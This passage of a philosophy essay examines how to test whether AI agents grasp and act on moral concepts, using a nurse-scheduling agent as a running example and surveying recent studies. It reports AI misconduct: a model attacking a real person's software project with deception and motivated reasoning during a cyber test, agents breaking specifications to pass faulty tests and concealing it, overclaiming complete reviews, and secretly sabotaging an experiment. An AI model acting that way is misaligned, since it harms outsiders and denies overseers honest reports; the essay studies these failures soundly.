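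Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) seem to have been the first to run either test systematically, in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, using GPT-4, a leading language model of the time. They used ten scenarios from the earlier research on offenders, five moral, such as an armed robbery, and five conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and chose the best answer for each. For GPT-4, they used the first answer every time, with a limit of 600 characters.

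The researchers analysed the responses of 286 American adults, who compared two answers to each scenario without knowing that a computer had written one of them. Only seven guessed that some of the answers did not come from a person. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten measures, including how intelligent, fair and trustworthy they seemed, and saw no clear difference in how compassionate, emotional or biased they were. GPT-4 therefore passed something like the comparative test. The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair. About 80% identified the computer's answer more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Most of them mentioned word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's answers were a little longer.

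These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is an old model and later ones write better. They also provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 has moral concepts, because participants read ten short statements and could not ask a follow-up question. A student who had copied the same statements from a textbook would have scored just as well.

### What current work asks for

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that most check only whether a model agrees with human judgements about carefully prepared cases. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

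*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the difficulties that the roadmap names. The *facsimile problem* is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training text instead of reasoning about the case. *Moral multidimensionality* means that the right answer usually depends on many considerations, mixed in with irrelevant ones. *Pluralism* means that there is often no single standard to mark the answers against, because norms differ between cultures and domains and one model can answer from several incompatible points of view.

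UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the remedies. Testers should invent cases that a model is unlikely to have met, such as the roadmap's example of an artificial insemination with tangled family relationships. They should also vary the wording and format of each question, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list. And they should change one detail at a time. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Pluralism is harder to address, and the roadmap suggests an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap and teaches at the university, does not believe that current systems have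 moral competence, though he thinks that future ones might.

Several studies have tried parts of this programme. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored models on whether they identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them, connected them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgement and noticed when information was missing. The models generally did better than ordinary people on standard cases, but several did worse when the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details. A planning agent's work looks much more like these harder cases, because nothing in a patient's record marks which of its forty entries raises a moral question.

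Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether nine leading models would decide alike when only the wording changed. In one of their three scenarios, a customer-service agent is told to recommend a better plan to customers whose plan doesn't suit them, and a confused elderly customer has already refused one because of the cost. Both choices were meant to be defensible, so the researchers did not mark them right or wrong. They wrote each scenario in five ways, at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. In the worst case, a model almost always chose an action under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. We would not expect this of a model that simply found the choice difficult. None of the nine decided coherently across all three scenarios.

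Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested another kind of consistency. If cruelty is worse than disloyalty and disloyalty is worse than irreverence, then cruelty is worse than irreverence. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, over many pairs. Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, and only 8 fitted one decisively. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, the ranking changed, or broke down differently, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When they averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking much like most people's, but for three of the four it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Averaged answers can therefore suggest a settled view that the model doesn't have. The study measured the models' first word, before any reasoning, and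 models may do better when they can reason first.

Irrelevant circumstances also affect how people behave. In psychological experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Building on these experiments in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions put to four models. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by over 30% in the most affected model, a small one, while GPT-4.1 barely changed on several of the tests. Since almost everyone has such lapses, a single one does not show that a speaker lacks the concept of wrongness.

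Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, revisited a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should mention. They asked three leading models, whose free answers had scored only 68 to 72%, to write marking schemes themselves. These covered 83.6 to 89.0% of what the philosophers' schemes contained, and even small models' schemes covered over 80%. Models can evidently identify many of the considerations that bear on a case, but they are less reliable at raising them unprompted and at giving them the same weight each time.

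Most of these methods need a person to supply the right answer or another model to do the marking, and that model may not be morally competent itself. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should not matter. The nursing company could test its own agent in a similar way, by changing the patient's name, the day and the order of the details in the insulin case and checking whether the agent still mentions the insulin. But an agent that was wrong in the same way every time would pass, so the company would also need cases in which the right answer changes.

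### Whether "wrong" can be grasped without moral emotions

All of these tests assume that an agent that feels nothing can use moral concepts correctly. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He thinks we can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are justified, such as guilt when we have done wrong and anger when someone has wronged us. He compares this with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that measures the light coming from things could identify red things and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But she would not grasp why red goes with some moods and blue with others, because that depends on how the colours look. Similarly, an agent without moral emotions would miss something that the rest of us grasp when we call an act wrong.

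Semler replies that this standard is too strict. It is implausible that the blind woman has no concept of red just because she can't draw some conclusions. It isn't clear that she can't draw them, since she can learn that blue calms people and might work out from the colour of fire and blood that red suggests anger. Semler thinks we would have to try to build a machine without feelings to find out whether it could use "wrong" correctly. She adds that a being that worked exactly as we do but had no experiences would use the concept exactly as we use it.

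Rodogno could answer that such a being would use the word as we do and still not mean what we mean, so Semler's last point will not persuade anyone who doubts that concepts are abilities. Her other replies are stronger because they concern things we can test. The company's agent might learn that the daughter's anger is justified, that it would be less justified if the nurse had been in a car crash, and that the nurse who found the patient has no reason to feel guilty. If the agent kept getting such questions right in new cases, it would be hard to maintain that correct use requires the emotions. Rodogno could still say that correct use is not enough, but that objection applies to every behavioural test.

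### Different rules that fit the same answers

If the agent answers 500 questions about late visits correctly, it may think that endangering patients is wrong, but its answers might also fit a rule against moving a visit when the record carries a warning, or a rule against moving one when somebody is likely to complain.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), with a pupil who learns to count in twos. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1,000 and then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982 with an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, his answers fit both operations, so they don't show which one he had in mind. Asking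 what he would say about larger numbers doesn't settle the matter either, because people make mistakes, and what he would say may not be what he ought to say.

Any finite set of answers fits more than one rule, whether a person or a machine gives them, so 500 more questions of the same kind add little. The tester should think of another rule that the agent might be following and find a case where that rule gives a different answer. For example, suppose a patient has no relatives, his record shows only that he lives alone on the fourth floor, and the lift has just broken down. An agent concerned only with warnings and complaints would see no problem, but one concerned for patients would. The moral/conventional task works in the same way, by separating "this is wrong" from "they don't allow this".

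In practice we do not worry that a child who adds correctly up to 50 is following some other rule that gives different answers for larger numbers, because children almost never do. We have no comparable experience with language models, and they may follow rules that would not occur to us. Liga and colleagues found that some features inside their models seemed to respond to moral content but mostly responded to the word "morally" in the question. A tester who always used that word could not tell the two apart, so she should also vary the wording, order and length of her questions.

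Moral concepts are harder to test for than arithmetical ones, because people who share the concept of wrongness may still disagree about whether an act is wrong. If the agent says that it was wrong to cancel a Sunday visit to a healthy widower, it may have an unusual concept of wrongness, or it may hold an opinion that the tester doesn't share. Asking for its reasons can help the tester decide which. If it answers that the visit was the only company he had all week, she can recognise this as a moral reason even if she would have cancelled the visit herself. If it answers that Sunday visits have odd numbers in the schedule, she has grounds to think that it means something different by "wrong".

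## Testing whether moral concepts guide what the agent does

Suppose the nursing company's agent passes all the tests of moral concepts. When a tester asks about moving the insulin visit, it says that this would be wrong and explains why. Then, on a busy Monday, it plans forty rounds and meets its efficiency target, but moves the insulin visit to the afternoon. The agent can use the word "wrong" correctly, but this ability does not stop it from moving the visit.

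People also sometimes fail to use their moral concepts when they act, and philosophers have described several ways this happens. If a machine judges well but acts badly, our conclusions about it should depend on which of these failures its behaviour resembles.

### How people fall short of their own judgements

A nurse puts the wrong dressing on a patient and knows she ought to tell the family, but she puts off the call all day and goes home without making it. This is weakness of will, which means acting against one's judgement about what one ought to do. We can tell she means the judgement because it affects her in other ways. She feels guilty all evening, and the next day she asks a colleague to stand beside her while she dials. We blame her for the delay, so weakness of will doesn't count against her being a moral agent.

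The British philosopher R. M. Hare observed in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use a moral word as if in inverted commas, to report what others call good or wrong without endorsing it. A man may say that he "ought" to go to his cousin's wedding, meaning only that his family would say so. He isn't weak-willed if he goes fishing instead, because he never judged that he should attend.

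Hare believed that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something, and is able to do it, does it. He therefore had to say that the nurse was unable to make the call or that she used "ought" in less than its full meaning. Most philosophers think this is too strict, since she seems both sincere and able to dial. But Hare's point about inverted commas applies well to large language models. A model learns the word "wrong" from text in which people call things wrong, so it might predict very accurately what people would call wrong, and pass every test of moral concepts as the man who went fishing would, without this affecting what it does.

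Psychopathic people, most of whom probably have moral concepts, are the hardest case. Semler sets out two ways to understand them. They may be bad moral agents, who apply moral concepts correctly but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to follow them. Or they may not be moral agents at all. Some philosophers think this is because they do not feel what other people feel. Semler replies that they are also poor at governing themselves by reasons in general, which could explain just as well why they are not moral agents.

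If psychopaths are bad moral agents, then an agent that knows it is wrong to delay the insulin and delays it anyway may be blameworthy, and its bad record does not exempt it. If psychopaths are not moral agents, then an agent whose correct answers never affect its conduct is exempt. It helps to ask whether the agent responds to other reasons. If the company's agent adjusts its plans to traffic and staff illness but never to a patient's danger, it does not have a general problem with governing itself, but we would still need to know whether it can take the danger into account.

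### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that produced an act, such as deliberation, habit or an overwhelming craving, and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different. The process must be *receptive* to reasons, meaning that the person recognises them, and *reactive*, meaning that the person acts on them.

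Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. A person must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who would refuse a football ticket at £1,000 but buy the same ticket at £2,000 doesn't grasp how price counts against buying. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person has a strong enough reason to act differently and, by the same process, does so for that reason.

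This allows Fischer and Ravizza to blame the weak-willed. The nurse would have phoned at once if the wrong dressing had put the patient's life in danger, so she can act on reasons and is responsible for not acting on this one. They defend the low requirement by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a person who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. This is plausible for the nurse but less so for a large language model, whose response to each sort of reason may depend on how its developers trained it to handle that sort. The company's agent reacts to traffic every day, but we can't infer from this that it can react to a patient's danger.

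Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing morally relevant features, treating them as reasons, and changing one's conduct accordingly. She imagines Aleks, who can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a longer path that would hurt nobody. Aleks might notice that the bystander would be hurt without counting this against the quick path. Someone who is bad at reading faces might know that pain counts against an act but fail to notice it. The timetable would look the same whether the company's agent had overlooked the warning about insulin, read it and given it no weight, or counted it against moving the visit and moved the visit anyway.

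### Matched cases

The tester can learn more from pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. She writes 100 pairs in which only a morally relevant fact changes. For example, two patients have identical records, except that one has nobody to inject his insulin and the other's wife injects his. The agent should keep the first man's eight o'clock visit, but it has a good reason to move the second man's, because that would save driving time. She writes another 100 pairs in which only the wording changes. For example, one record says the dose "must not be late" and the other says the patient "needs his insulin on time". She then has the agent plan the rounds and records what it does with each visit.

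Agent A acts differently within a pair in 90 of the pairs where the fact changes and 8 of the pairs where the wording changes. We can use the 8 to estimate how unsteady it is. If it departs from what it would usually do in about 4% of cases, the chance that it does so in exactly one of two equivalent cases is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 8%. The same lapses would make it act the same way in both cases in about 8 of the pairs where the fact changes, so an agent that always set out to act on the fact would act differently in only about 92. Agent A's 90 is close to this, so its conduct depends almost entirely on the fact.

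Agent B acts differently in 55 of the pairs where the fact changes and 50 of the pairs where the wording changes. An agent that tossed a coin for each visit would score about 50 on both. With 100 pairs of each kind, a gap of up to about 14 could plausibly be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the patient's danger made any difference to its actions. Agent B might still be able to explain well why late insulin is wrong, in which case it has the concept but does not use it to decide what to do.

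The direction of each change matters too. If Agent B were choosing at random, only about half of its 55 changes would protect the patient who is in danger. If 50 of them protected him, his danger did influence the agent, though a change of wording could easily override that influence. An agent might also change consistently in the wrong direction. A swindler who raises his price when he learns that a widow is confused has noticed the morally relevant fact but treats it as an opportunity. An agent that kept giving the late visits to patients without relatives, because they rarely complain, would be exploiting their situation in the same way.

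Running some cases twice without changes would also help, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this randomness would otherwise look like an effect of wording. The company should switch off any separate safety filter during the test, so that it tests the model and not the filter. The facts it changes should not all concern insulin.

### Wording and inaction in models' moral choices

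Nobody seems to have published exactly this test for a planning agent, but several studies have measured how much wording affects the moral choices of language models. The best known is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes giving GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 realistic dilemmas and asking them either to give advice or to answer as study participants. It compares their answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people.

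The models showed two biases. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing. Yes–no bias means that the answer depends on how the question is phrased, so a model might answer no both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted when the researchers used everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, such as whether to help a roommate. People also tend to prefer inaction, but less strongly than the models did, and their answers stayed fairly stable when the questions were reworded.

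Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' judgements. They concluded that some earlier findings about the moral views of language models did not hold up.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of omission bias, with 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version he waits for your instruction, and in the second he will kill the deer unless you stop him. A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should give the instruction in the first version and do nothing in the second. The test covered eight models, mostly older or smaller ones. Gemma 3 12B was the most biased, choosing to do nothing in both versions of 55% of the dilemmas.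 Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least biased, doing so in 6%, but it chose to intervene in both versions of 23%.

Larger models in the same family were less biased. The rate fell from 49% in the small version of Llama 3.1 to 11% in the large one. These figures probably overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On average, the models showed the bias in about 30% of the included dilemmas and 12% of the excluded ones.

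Some of this may not be a fault. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and someone might reasonably refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. The tester should not vary whether the agent acts or lets something happen in pairs meant to differ only in wording, because that difference can matter morally, whereas the labels "Case 1" and "(A)" cannot.

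Newer models still show these effects. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten leading models over 1.35 million trials, varying how much they reasoned before answering. He independently varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels. At every reasoning setting, each model's answers shifted with at least one of these factors. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, reversing the question had an effect of 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible. GPT-5.6 Luna clearly tended to choose the answer that approved of the proposed course of action, whatever its label. Huang found this tendency by separating the other factors; when he simply reversed the question, the model seemed almost free of bias.

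Huang also found that the models had fairly steady opinions. Their ratings of the options on a scale varied much less with the wording than their yes-or-no answers did. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results agreed closely with the ratings. So some of the inconsistency in earlier studies probably came from forcing a one-word answer. But all these studies measured what models said about dilemmas, and a planning agent's steady opinions are of little use to patients unless they affect how it reschedules visits.

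### When answers and acts diverge

An accident provided some of the best evidence about whether models act on their moral judgements. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software project belonging to a real person unconnected with the test, and used deception to help the attack succeed. No real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described its target as a simulated character who was part of the exercise.

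*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this false belief explained the attack. A model on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model carry on, in a simulation with no internet connection, or asked it about the target. With about four insertions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. With all 16, it still carried on with the attack in every replay.

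In a matched-case test, this would count as a case where a fact changed but the act did not. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 replays. So the prohibition usually stopped the model, although the danger to a person had not. The moral/conventional task, by contrast, tests whether an agent recognises that harm matters whatever anybody permits or forbids. If Fischer and Ravizza are right that an agent able to react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason, the 22 replays in which the model stopped show that it could have acted on the harm as well. A safer conclusion is that it can act on prohibitions.

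Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three.

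This resembles weakness of will, though not exactly, because the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. The model didn't judge the attack harmful and then carry it out in one train of thought. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many runs, the model may therefore have failed at the first of Semler's abilities, noticing what matters morally, even though it could do so when asked.

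In other runs, the models considered the possibility of harm and dismissed it. When the researchers asked whether the target was real, the models often gave bad arguments that the target was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's owner was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

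People do something similar. A man who finds a wallet may persuade himself that its owner is rich and will not miss the money. We do not accept his belief as an excuse, because he believes it only so that he can keep the money. If the model's belief came from its aim of completing the task, it is a poor excuse for the same reason. Järviniemi and colleagues think it probably did, but they say their evidence is indirect, because they knew little about how the developers had trained the models. They also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what produced a decision.

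The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios in which a model might attack an outsider to complete its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, did so in 1% or fewer. However, when Opus 5 held back, the main reason in its written reasoning was that attacking would be harmful or outside the limits of its task, whereas GPT-5.5's main reason was practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. A tester could check this with matched cases in which only the obstacles change. Some of the newer models may also have held back because they suspected a test.

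### Whether the agent controls what it does

Many philosophers think that nobody is morally responsible without free will, and most people would doubt that a computer program has it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that some AI systems could. He thinks an agent has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. In his view, we should think a system meets these conditions if describing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than any other description.

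For List, an agent controls its acts when its goals and intentions make the difference to them. His example is raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and he would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. A record with new wording is a slightly different circumstance, so Agent B fails the second condition. Any concern it has for patients doesn't reliably lead to the same act. To check the first condition for Agent A, the company could instruct it, in a simulation, to disregard patients' safety, and see whether it then moved the visits.

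A common objection is that a computer's state at one moment may determine its state at the next, which would leave it no alternatives. List replies that the alternatives need to exist only at the level at which we describe the system as an agent. If we describe the company's agent by its beliefs and goals, more than one act may be possible, even if a full description of its electronics allows only one. He thinks the same is true of people and their brain cells. Fischer and Ravizza don't need this argument, since they hold that a person can be responsible without alternatives, as long as the process behind the act responds to reasons.

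List does not ascribe free will to a thermostat or a chess computer, because we can explain what they do without mentioning choice. Like Sullins, he asks which explanation we need, but he treats our need for an explanation in terms of choice only as evidence of a real capacity.

Free will in this sense is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. List thinks great apes probably have it, but that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. If the aim of completing its task best explains Mythos 5's attack, Mythos 5 might well have controlled the attack in List's sense. The problem would then be that this aim outweighed any concern for the person it was attacking.

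### Whether conduct can express a lack of good will

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that an AI system can be to blame for lacking such a concern. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He comes across a man lying in the road and runs him over, because he cannot drive round him, stopping would take time, and his passengers are too deep in conversation to notice. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. It detects a man in the same situation, makes the same calculation and runs him over too. Travis's act is ruthless and shows that he lacks good will. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of Tesber's.

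Altehenger and colleagues argue that a machine can be literally indifferent. They draw on a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy for an act if the act results from a desire for something bad or from the lack of a desire for something good. Tesber desires profit and has no desire to avoid killing people.

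This assumes that a taxi can have desires. Altehenger and colleagues review the main theories of desire. Some philosophers identify a desire with a tendency to do whatever one thinks will bring about a result, or with an inner state that has the function of causing such behaviour. Others identify it with a feature of a system that learns from rewards. Tesber could have a desire in any of these senses. Another theory holds that desires require feelings, and it is an open question whether machines can have feelings.

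It is also unclear how something missing can explain an act. Altehenger and colleagues borrow an example from Arpaly and Schroeder. We can sensibly say that the crops failed because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. So Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing explains what it did only if it could easily have had that desire and would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues think it could have, because its designers could have built the desire in, or Tesber could have learned it.

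Altehenger and colleagues use the same point to answer the objection that their theory would make toddlers and rattlesnakes blameworthy. Biology prevents toddlers and rattlesnakes from having a desire to do right, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain their behaviour. But this has the odd result that Tesber is blameworthy and a rattlesnake is not, partly because somebody else could more easily have changed Tesber. That seems at least as good a reason to blame the designers, and Altehenger and colleagues accept that the designers may be blameworthy too.

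Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots can't be responsible because engineers give them their characters, which makes them like manipulated people. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless if wicked neuroscientists had made him so. It might be unfair to punish him, but it would be right to call him ruthless and disapprove of what he did. They claim that Tesber is blameworthy only in this sense, which is called attributability. If readers still find this conclusion absurd, they say, that counts against either the theory of blame or some very influential theories of desire.

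The argument shows that a machine's conduct can reveal what it does and doesn't aim at. It is less clear whether this amounts to a lack of good will, because the argument doesn't require Tesber to have moral concepts. Altehenger and colleagues accept that, if desires are features of reward learning, even a program in a computer game can desire its player's approval. A simple delivery robot that learned its route from rewards might therefore count as ruthless. But when we call Travis ruthless, we assume he knows what it means to kill someone. The nursing company's agent is more like Travis than Tesber is, because it can explain exactly why late insulin is wrong, so the charge of callousness against it is easier to take seriously.

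The agent's conduct would still have to follow a pattern to reveal care or callousness. Agent B's late visits would reveal neither, because they depend on little more than chance. If an agent consistently gave the late visits to patients who had nobody to complain for them, then on this theory the daughter could fittingly call it callous. Altehenger and colleagues think such blame is worthwhile even if the machine cannot understand it, because it is a way of protesting and can lead other people to discuss what happened. But such blame does not by itself entitle the daughter to demand the agent's reasons or ask it to make amends.

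## Testing how the agent answers for its own faults

Even an agent that usually acts on moral reasons will sometimes get things wrong, as careful people do. We judge people partly by what they do after a mistake. Someone who takes responsibility for a fault notices it without prompting, reports it, gives the reasons they acted on, accepts the act as their own, makes amends and acts differently afterwards. An artificial agent could do only some of these things, and some are much easier to fake than others.

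### Noticing the fault and reporting it

When the nurse finds the diabetic patient confused and very ill at three in the afternoon, she adds a note to his record. The company's agent has noticed its fault if, without anyone asking, it connects this note with its own decision to move the visit, rather than just marking the visit as completed. It earns little credit for finding the fault after a manager writes, "Check whether you made any mistakes today," because it then knows what to look for, and an agent eager to please might report a mistake even if it had made none.

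The agent should then tell the manager and the family straight away that it moved the visit even though the record said the morning dose must not be late. An evening summary saying that all the day's visits took place and one patient went to hospital would be true but not enough, because a manager who read it would not learn that the agent had anything to do with the patient's illness.

AI agents often fail to admit gaps in their own work. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had done it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading one line counted as opening it. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% came with a false claim to have covered everything, 27.5% did not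 mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

Some of those agents may not have realised that they had skipped anything, in which case they failed at noticing, not at reporting. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, separated these two failures. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also said they would accept its work when all the tests passed. No honest solution could both follow the specification and pass every test.

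Five of the seven models cheated in most of their runs, usually by breaking the specification to satisfy the faulty test. Two AI judges read the agents' reasoning and reports from all 467 cheating runs. In 97% of these runs, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. In 34% of the runs, the agent recognised the conflict but either left it out of its report or implied that the code followed the specification.

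Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120, but explained what it had done in 70 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. Unclear instructions contributed a lot to the cheating, which disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the specification took priority and that they could leave the test failing and report the conflict. An agent that hides its choice is still at fault, even if unclear instructions may excuse the choice itself.

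Anthropic describes a model that secretly spoiled an AI experiment it objected to and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but said so. In the home-care case, an agent like the first would admit its fault only if the daughter suspected something and asked.

A tester should compare the agent's reports with the log of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for thousands of real sessions in which programmers used coding agents, and found that the agents' final reports covered about one action in eleven. That need not be a fault, since readers don't need to know about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports drifted towards what they had planned to do.

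A human should probably compare the report with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported the agents' claims, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions about how often agents make false claims.

### Giving the reasons it acted on

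The daughter asks why the agent moved the visit. It might reply, "I wanted to save 22 minutes of driving, and I gave the warning about your father's insulin too little weight." If true, this counts as an answer even though the reason is bad, because she can object to it. "Scheduling depends on many factors" gives her nothing to object to. "We were short of nurses that morning" would be a better reason, but it would not be an answer if the shortage did not affect the decision.

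In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf argues that care robots can be answerable without being accountable, and that the people they affect may be entitled to demand explanations from them. The subjective side of answerability is the agent's reasons and justifications, and the objective side is whether other people can understand the explanation and whether it is morally good. He thinks current robots can be sincere only in a minimal sense. The daughter can judge the objective side by reading the agent's letter, but she can't tell from the letter alone whether the reasons in it are the ones that moved the agent.

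Language models often give reasons that did not lead to their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, but almost never mentioned the pattern when they explained their choices. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

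People also give false explanations for their own behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that its position had influenced them. We still hold shoppers answerable for what they do, so an occasional false explanation should not disqualify an agent.

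However, a model may not predict its own behaviour any better than an outsider would. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports how well models predicted their own behaviour in nine tests, including whether they would give way when a user pushed back. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was just as high, at 0.28, when the researchers asked the models how capable AI agents in general would behave. In *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers 14 models doing everyday tasks, the models' descriptions of their usual habits only partly matched what they did.

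The company can check the agent's explanation by testing the agent on a matched case in which moving the visit would save no time. If the agent moved the original visit to save 22 minutes, it should keep this one at eight. If it moves this one too, its explanation was wrong, even if it sounded frank.

### Owning the act

The agent takes responsibility for the act if it says, "I moved the visit, and I should have kept it at eight," but not if it says that "the scheduling system" caused a delay, as though it were describing something other than itself. If the hospital also gave the patient the wrong drug, an agent that takes the blame for that too has not understood what it did. The agent may point out that the company set the efficiency target, as long as it doesn't use the target to deny its own part.

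Fischer and Ravizza, whose account of reasons-responsiveness the previous section described, make taking responsibility a condition of being responsible. They hold that the process behind an act must be the agent's own, and that it becomes so when the agent takes responsibility for acting from it. This has three parts:

1. The agent sees itself as the source of what it does, so that its choices make a difference in the world.
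2. It accepts that it is a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, because of how it acts.
3. It bases this view of itself on the evidence in an appropriate way.

They mean a lasting view of oneself, not a statement made after each fault. Children form this view as they see the effects of what they do and as their parents praise and scold them. The third part excludes a man if scientists planted his view of himself directly in his brain.

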